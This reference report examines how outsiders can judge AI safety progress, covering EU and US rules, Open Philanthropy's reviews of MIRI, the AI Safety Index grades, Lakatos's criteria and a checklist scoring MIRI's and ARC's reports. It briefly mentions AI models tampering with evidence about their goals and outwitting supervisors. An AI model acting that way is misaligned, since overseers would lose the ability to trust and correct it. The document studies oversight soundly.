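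The EU code requires the most detail but gives most of it to officials. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must give the EU's AI Office a full report on a model around the time they release it. They may go ahead with the model only if they judge its risk acceptable by criteria set in advance. This comes close to requiring a safety case, but the companies write the criteria themselves, and outsiders may see only a summary. New York's original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

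None of these rules requires a complete solution, or even a concrete design, for making AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. California requires a company to describe how it sets danger thresholds and chooses safeguards, which it can do without looking far beyond its current models. New York's amended law requires no more than California's on this point.

The EU code goes furthest. Its signatories must define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached, outline the safeguards they would need at each level, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. This obliges them to plan ahead, but the outline can consist of safeguards that nobody has invented, and the code does not require evidence that they would work on a system able to outwit its supervisors.

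Anthropic's policy includes a more demanding standard for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals. The argument should allow for the possibility that the model has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic promises to delay its own work until it can make such an argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model with this ability. If its competitors can already make strong safety arguments, it promises to delay until it can match them. It does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with less careful competitors.

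## How outsiders can judge a progress report

Most people who read a progress report can't check the work in it. A donor may not know the mathematics, and a legislator has never seen a company's internal models. These readers can trust the judgement of people better placed to check the work, as Anthropic's readers do when they rely on METR, or look at how well a group's earlier claims have held up.

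### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky had to decide again about the Singularity Institute, which he had criticised in 2012. By then it had become MIRI and moved to full-time technical research, and he was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. In 2011 he had given his own intuition little weight because he knew little about AI, but now he had experts to ask.

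Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for the five results from the previous 18 months that it considered most noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth with how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up four of the papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

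Open Philanthropy asked whether solving MIRI's problems would reduce the danger from AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on them. Readers often confuse these two questions. The advisers generally didn't think solving the problems would be crucial to reducing the danger. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. As for progress, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from one paper that its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Altogether, the output looked like what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

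Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It recommended $500,000 for one year instead, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had strong reservations about the research and was paying for other things as well, so an outsider who knew only about the grant might have mistaken it for approval of the research. Open Philanthropy valued MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, wanted more people and more kinds of thinking in the field, and felt it owed something for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It also thought its own technical verdict might be wrong, because so few people were clearly qualified to give one.

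MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and the disappointing reviews were weak evidence about MIRI's progress. The prediction deserves some weight because MIRI made it before the review. But a group that expects qualified strangers to miss the value of its work has to suggest another test, or a funder has no way to judge it. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI's staff. MIRI's director at least called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*).

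The choice of papers also limited what the reviewers could learn. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what another new hire might contribute and partly because Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on some of its older work. In a field this small, the people best able to judge a group have often worked with it. MIRI thought its newest result, on "logical induction", was its best, but it had not yet written the result up and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

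### What changed in 2017

A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. By then MIRI had released logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. An unnamed machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had reviewed it very positively. Both the wider field and one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers regarded this researcher as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's work.

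The other main reason, unrelated to MIRI's research, was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research, though it now believed more firmly that the work had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable.

One enthusiastic review can be weak evidence if the funder asked many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 12 reviewers has a 10% chance of loving mediocre work and a 30% chance of loving excellent work. The chance that at least one of them loves it is 72% for mediocre work (1 − 0.9^12) and 99% for excellent work. Hearing that somebody was enthusiastic therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, which would raise a reader's probability that the work is excellent from 50% to 58%. Readers also need to know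 how many people the funder asked and what the others thought. Open Philanthropy came close to providing this, since it had published anonymous reviews of three of the papers in 2016.

An average can also mislead, because a funder looking for long shots may learn more from one excellent researcher who has understood the work than from eleven who have skimmed it. Open Philanthropy seems to have reasoned this way. That is defensible, but the public has to trust that the reviewer is excellent.

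A harder problem is that reviewers read old work while a grant pays for new work. The grant covered the years in which MIRI began its attempt to replace gradient descent (2017), made it secret (2018) and gave up on it (2020). The praise for logical induction was some evidence that MIRI's staff were talented, but not about a programme they had barely started.

Other funders should state in advance what they would need to see to renew a grant, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI in 2016. It wrote that before renewing its support in two years, it would probably need to see a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Outsiders could then judge the funder as well as MIRI. By that standard, the early renewal looks a little generous, since one good review made the case stronger but hardly easier for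 anyone else to evaluate.

### The AI Safety Index

No single funder can commission reviews of all the leading AI companies, and most companies wouldn't hand over their unpublished work. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine of them mainly on public information. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a survey, which five returned.

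Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and specialists in machine learning, governance or policy. Each reviewer graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain grades, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

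| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

Of the grades in the Index, those for existential safety come closest to an assessment of long-horizon research. This domain has four indicators. One is whether a company that wants to build AI at least as capable as people has published a credible and detailed strategy for catastrophic risks, covering alignment and control, governance, and planning. The others cover how the company monitors and controls its models in internal use, what safety research it publishes, and how it supports outside researchers.

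Even the three best companies had "no explicit safety strategy", in the reviewers' view, and did better than the rest only because of their research and their help to others. A D+ is therefore a grade for activity more than for a plan. One reviewer did credit Anthropic with a plan for reducing the risk, but called it "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to companies relying mainly on interpretability, because "detection is not prevention". That objection seems right, and it would apply to Amodei's 2027 goal even if Anthropic met it in full. (The summary of the Index puts the ceiling for this domain at C-, but no company in the table has more than a D+.)

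### What the grades can and can't tell a reader

The main weakness of the Future of Life Institute's assessment, which the Institute acknowledges, is that companies control what they disclose. This makes it hard to tell a company with a poor plan from one that keeps a good plan private. The staff also couldn't check most of what companies told them, and had to assume that official reports were true.

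Anthropic first disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters, one of its largest known safeguard failures, in its August risk report. The gap had ended before the Index's cutoff date, but the reviewers did not know about it when they gave Anthropic a B- for current harms, the best grade any company received in that domain.

The same method would give an F to a company with an excellent secret plan. This is somewhat fair, because the public can't rely on a plan that no outsider has seen. The grades are best read as a measure of how much a company has reassured outsiders, rather than how safe it is.

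The five companies that returned the survey also received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but returning the survey may also have raised their scores, because the answers fill gaps in the public evidence and returning the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai, which returned it, scored 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

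Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence. Someone who opposes the ban could reasonably object that this measures agreement rather than openness. The indicator's effect is small because it is one of ten in one of six domains.

Every domain counts equally, so the overall grade can hide the result that matters most to a particular reader. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9, a B-. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. A D+ could come from three reviewers who all gave a D+, or from three who gave a B, a D and an F.

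Small grade changes between editions of the Index deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and this edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The Index focuses on companies that have deployed leading models, so Safe Superintelligence Inc., which has released nothing, has no grade.

### Lakatos and the long record

Panels and reviewers judge a group at one moment, but the philosopher Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, wanted to judge a line of research over years. He argued that every research programme has a "hard core" of ideas that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. In his view, such adjustments are normal, and a single failure should not end a programme. He judged a programme by whether the adjusted theory predicts something new and whether some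 of those predictions come true.

Lakatos called a research programme "progressive" if it keeps predicting new facts and "degenerating" if it only explains away facts that other people have found. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it appeared in 1758, after his death. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in an advanced industrial country. When it happened in Russia instead, they worked out afterwards why their theory allowed it.

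Outsiders can judge safety research that has experiments by checking its predictions against the results. When Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, they predicted that detectors built from a few latents would do better on unfamiliar prompts, but the prediction failed. One failure doesn't make a research programme degenerate, but several years of them would if each was followed by a new explanation and no prediction succeeded.

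The usual objection, made by Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, is that the rule doesn't specify when to abandon a programme. A degenerating programme can recover, so its supporters can always ask for another five years. Lakatos accepted that it could be rational to persist, as long as people kept a public record of successes and failures and admitted when it was bad. He also thought that funders could refuse to pay. It is reasonable to let researchers continue with an idea they believe in but require a public record if they want somebody else's money. Dated milestones are a good way to keep one.

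### Can the criterion work without experiments?

A theory of how to align superhuman AI may have no experimental results to predict for a long time, but mathematics can still produce surprises. An idea is doing well if it solves a problem its inventors didn't have in mind, or suggests a conjecture that later turns out to be true.

Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, may be the better guide here. Its main example is the rule that, for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole sealed inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician can respond by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a real solid, which saves the rule but teaches nothing. Or they can find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and state the rule only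 for solids where that step works, which produces a better theorem. Readers can often tell which response a group has chosen even if they can't check the proof.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current agenda is a good case to try this on because it is nearly all mathematics. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs, is impractical for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

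ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that a method based on a model's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. Estimating the mean of the model's output *M* from 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε²Var(*M*). ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the model, some "mechanistic" method has an error no larger than this and takes roughly the same time or less. The full statement averages over many related questions so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

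The principle has led to new results. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes an estimation method for simple, untrained neural networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. This is progress in Lakatos's sense, although Hilton calls it only part of the "base case" and expects trained networks to be much harder. A successful prediction about trained networks would be far more impressive.

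The hard core is also visible in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from June 2026. When a simple argument about a computation fails, ARC expects a more sophisticated one to explain the failure, and no single counterexample can refute that belief. But the researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure in a network and use it, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". This would be a proper stopping condition if it had a deadline.

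Lakatos's criterion can't show whether a fruitful theory is relevant to AI. ARC could keep proving surprising theorems about random networks for twenty years without proving anything that applies to a trained one. Open Philanthropy was right to ask about relevance separately, and a reader who uses Lakatos's criterion has to do the same.

### A checklist, with two reports scored

The checklist below is for readers who have an hour and can't consult a panel of experts. A progress report gets 2 points for each question it answers about its main work, 1 for each it answers partly, and 0 for each it doesn't answer. The questions and scoring are original to this reference report.

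1. Does it compare results with targets that the group set earlier?
2. Could a stranger check the main results?
3. Does it describe what failed, and what the failure cost?
4. Does it explain what the results change about the final aim, and what is still missing?
5. Does it name a future result that would make the group change course?
6. Does it tell readers what it leaves out, and why?
7. Has anyone independent assessed the work?

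The older of the two reports, MIRI's *Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), appeared in January 2012 as the first of the Singularity Institute's monthly reports. Luke Muehlhauser introduced it by admitting that supporters were "in the dark" about what the Institute did. It covers a fundraiser, a new website, a donor database, an increase in free Google advertising from $10,000 to $40,000 a month, several articles, and plans for a separate rationality organisation. A paragraph on unpublished research lists about a dozen topics, including decision theory, brain-computer interfaces and nuclear extinction risks, but gives no findings.

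ARC's newest report, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, appeared on 4 December. ARC had hoped to show that mechanistic methods could always beat sampling slightly, instead of only matching it. With *n* samples, the expected squared error is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance. Adding up the errors for every *n* gives

σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

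which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always has a finite total. Hilton and colleagues found such methods for several kinds of problem, such as estimating how often a random logical formula comes out true. Then, just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture.

| Question | Singularity Institute, December 2011 | ARC, December 2026 |
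|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier targets | 1: over $40,000 raised towards $100,000, but no research targets | 1: a precise conjecture to prove or refute, but no date or forecast |
| 2. Checkable results | 1: readers can find the articles, but not the unpublished research | 2: a public paper, and a summary from which an AI model can rebuild the counterexample |
| 3. Failures and costs | 0: no failed work that month | 2: the main conjecture is very likely false, after about a person-year of work |
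| 4. Meaning for the final aim | 0: nothing on how the research brought Friendly AI closer | 1: explains what the counterexample changes, but not what else the agenda lacks |
| 5. Reasons to change course | 0: none | 0: explains why this line is ending, but names no result that would end the agenda |
| 6. Omissions | 1: most research stays unpublished for one to three years, if it ever appears | 2: the paper leaves out the counterexample, and ARC hasn't spent the time to present it properly |
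| 7. Independent assessment | 0: a new outside treasurer watches the money, but nobody assesses the research | 1: the proof checker Lean confirms the counterexample, but there is no outside view of what it means |
| Total out of 14 | 3 | 9 |

ARC's report is strongest in how it handles failure. Hilton and colleagues call the work a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. They also checked that the counterexample was a fundamental obstacle and not a loophole in their wording, so they didn't respond by redefining the hollow cube.

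Their weakest claim is that the counterexample is only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. They are right about the logic, since a method can match sampling without beating it. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and it had hoped the stronger conjecture would provide a formal substitute. Without either, nobody can give a decisive counterexample to the principle itself. The counterexample may therefore be a bigger setback for outsiders who want to judge ARC than for ARC itself.

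### Where fair judges could differ

A generous judge could give the Singularity Institute 6 points. Muehlhauser's admission of poor communication might count as reporting a failure, the treasurer as some independent assessment, and the explanation of how a rationality organisation would bring in money as a link to the final aim. The Institute's *Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) also followed up on its one clear target, announcing that the fundraiser had brought in much more than $100,000.

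A strict judge could also give ARC a 6. ARC was about to publish the conjecture when the model refuted it, so outsiders had little chance to hold ARC to it. The public explanation of the counterexample is a short summary written by an AI, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a proof is "checkable" if a computer has verified it but no person has explained it clearly. The judge might also discount OpenAI's part in the work, because the counterexample came from a direct collaboration and Christiano, who heads ARC and co-wrote the note, recently joined OpenAI's board, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). These ties don't affect the mathematics, since Lean's check doesn't depend on who found the proof, but they matter to anyone who wants an independent opinion on ARC's agenda.

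Two reports can get the same total if different people score them. The same judge should score both and publish the score for each line, so that others can dispute those scores instead of the total.

Judges also have to decide whether to count other documents. The June account lists the five ingredients that ARC's plan needs and openly identifies the missing ones. A judge who counted it would give ARC 2 points on the fourth question and 1 on the fifth, for a total of 11. That seems fair for a reader who already follows ARC, but a newcomer reading the December note might not know that the account exists.

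The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Singularity Institute. Its report was a newsletter for supporters, who wanted to know that someone was running the organisation properly, while ARC's is a research note for people who follow the mathematics. But the Institute soon saw the problem itself, and told supporters in MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it is hard to know whether an organisation's achievements are noteworthy without a measure of success defined beforehand.

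Judges who agree on every line may still disagree about funding, because a report can score 14 and still describe research that would never make AI safer. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI was working on the right problems, and a perfect progress report would not have resolved that doubt.
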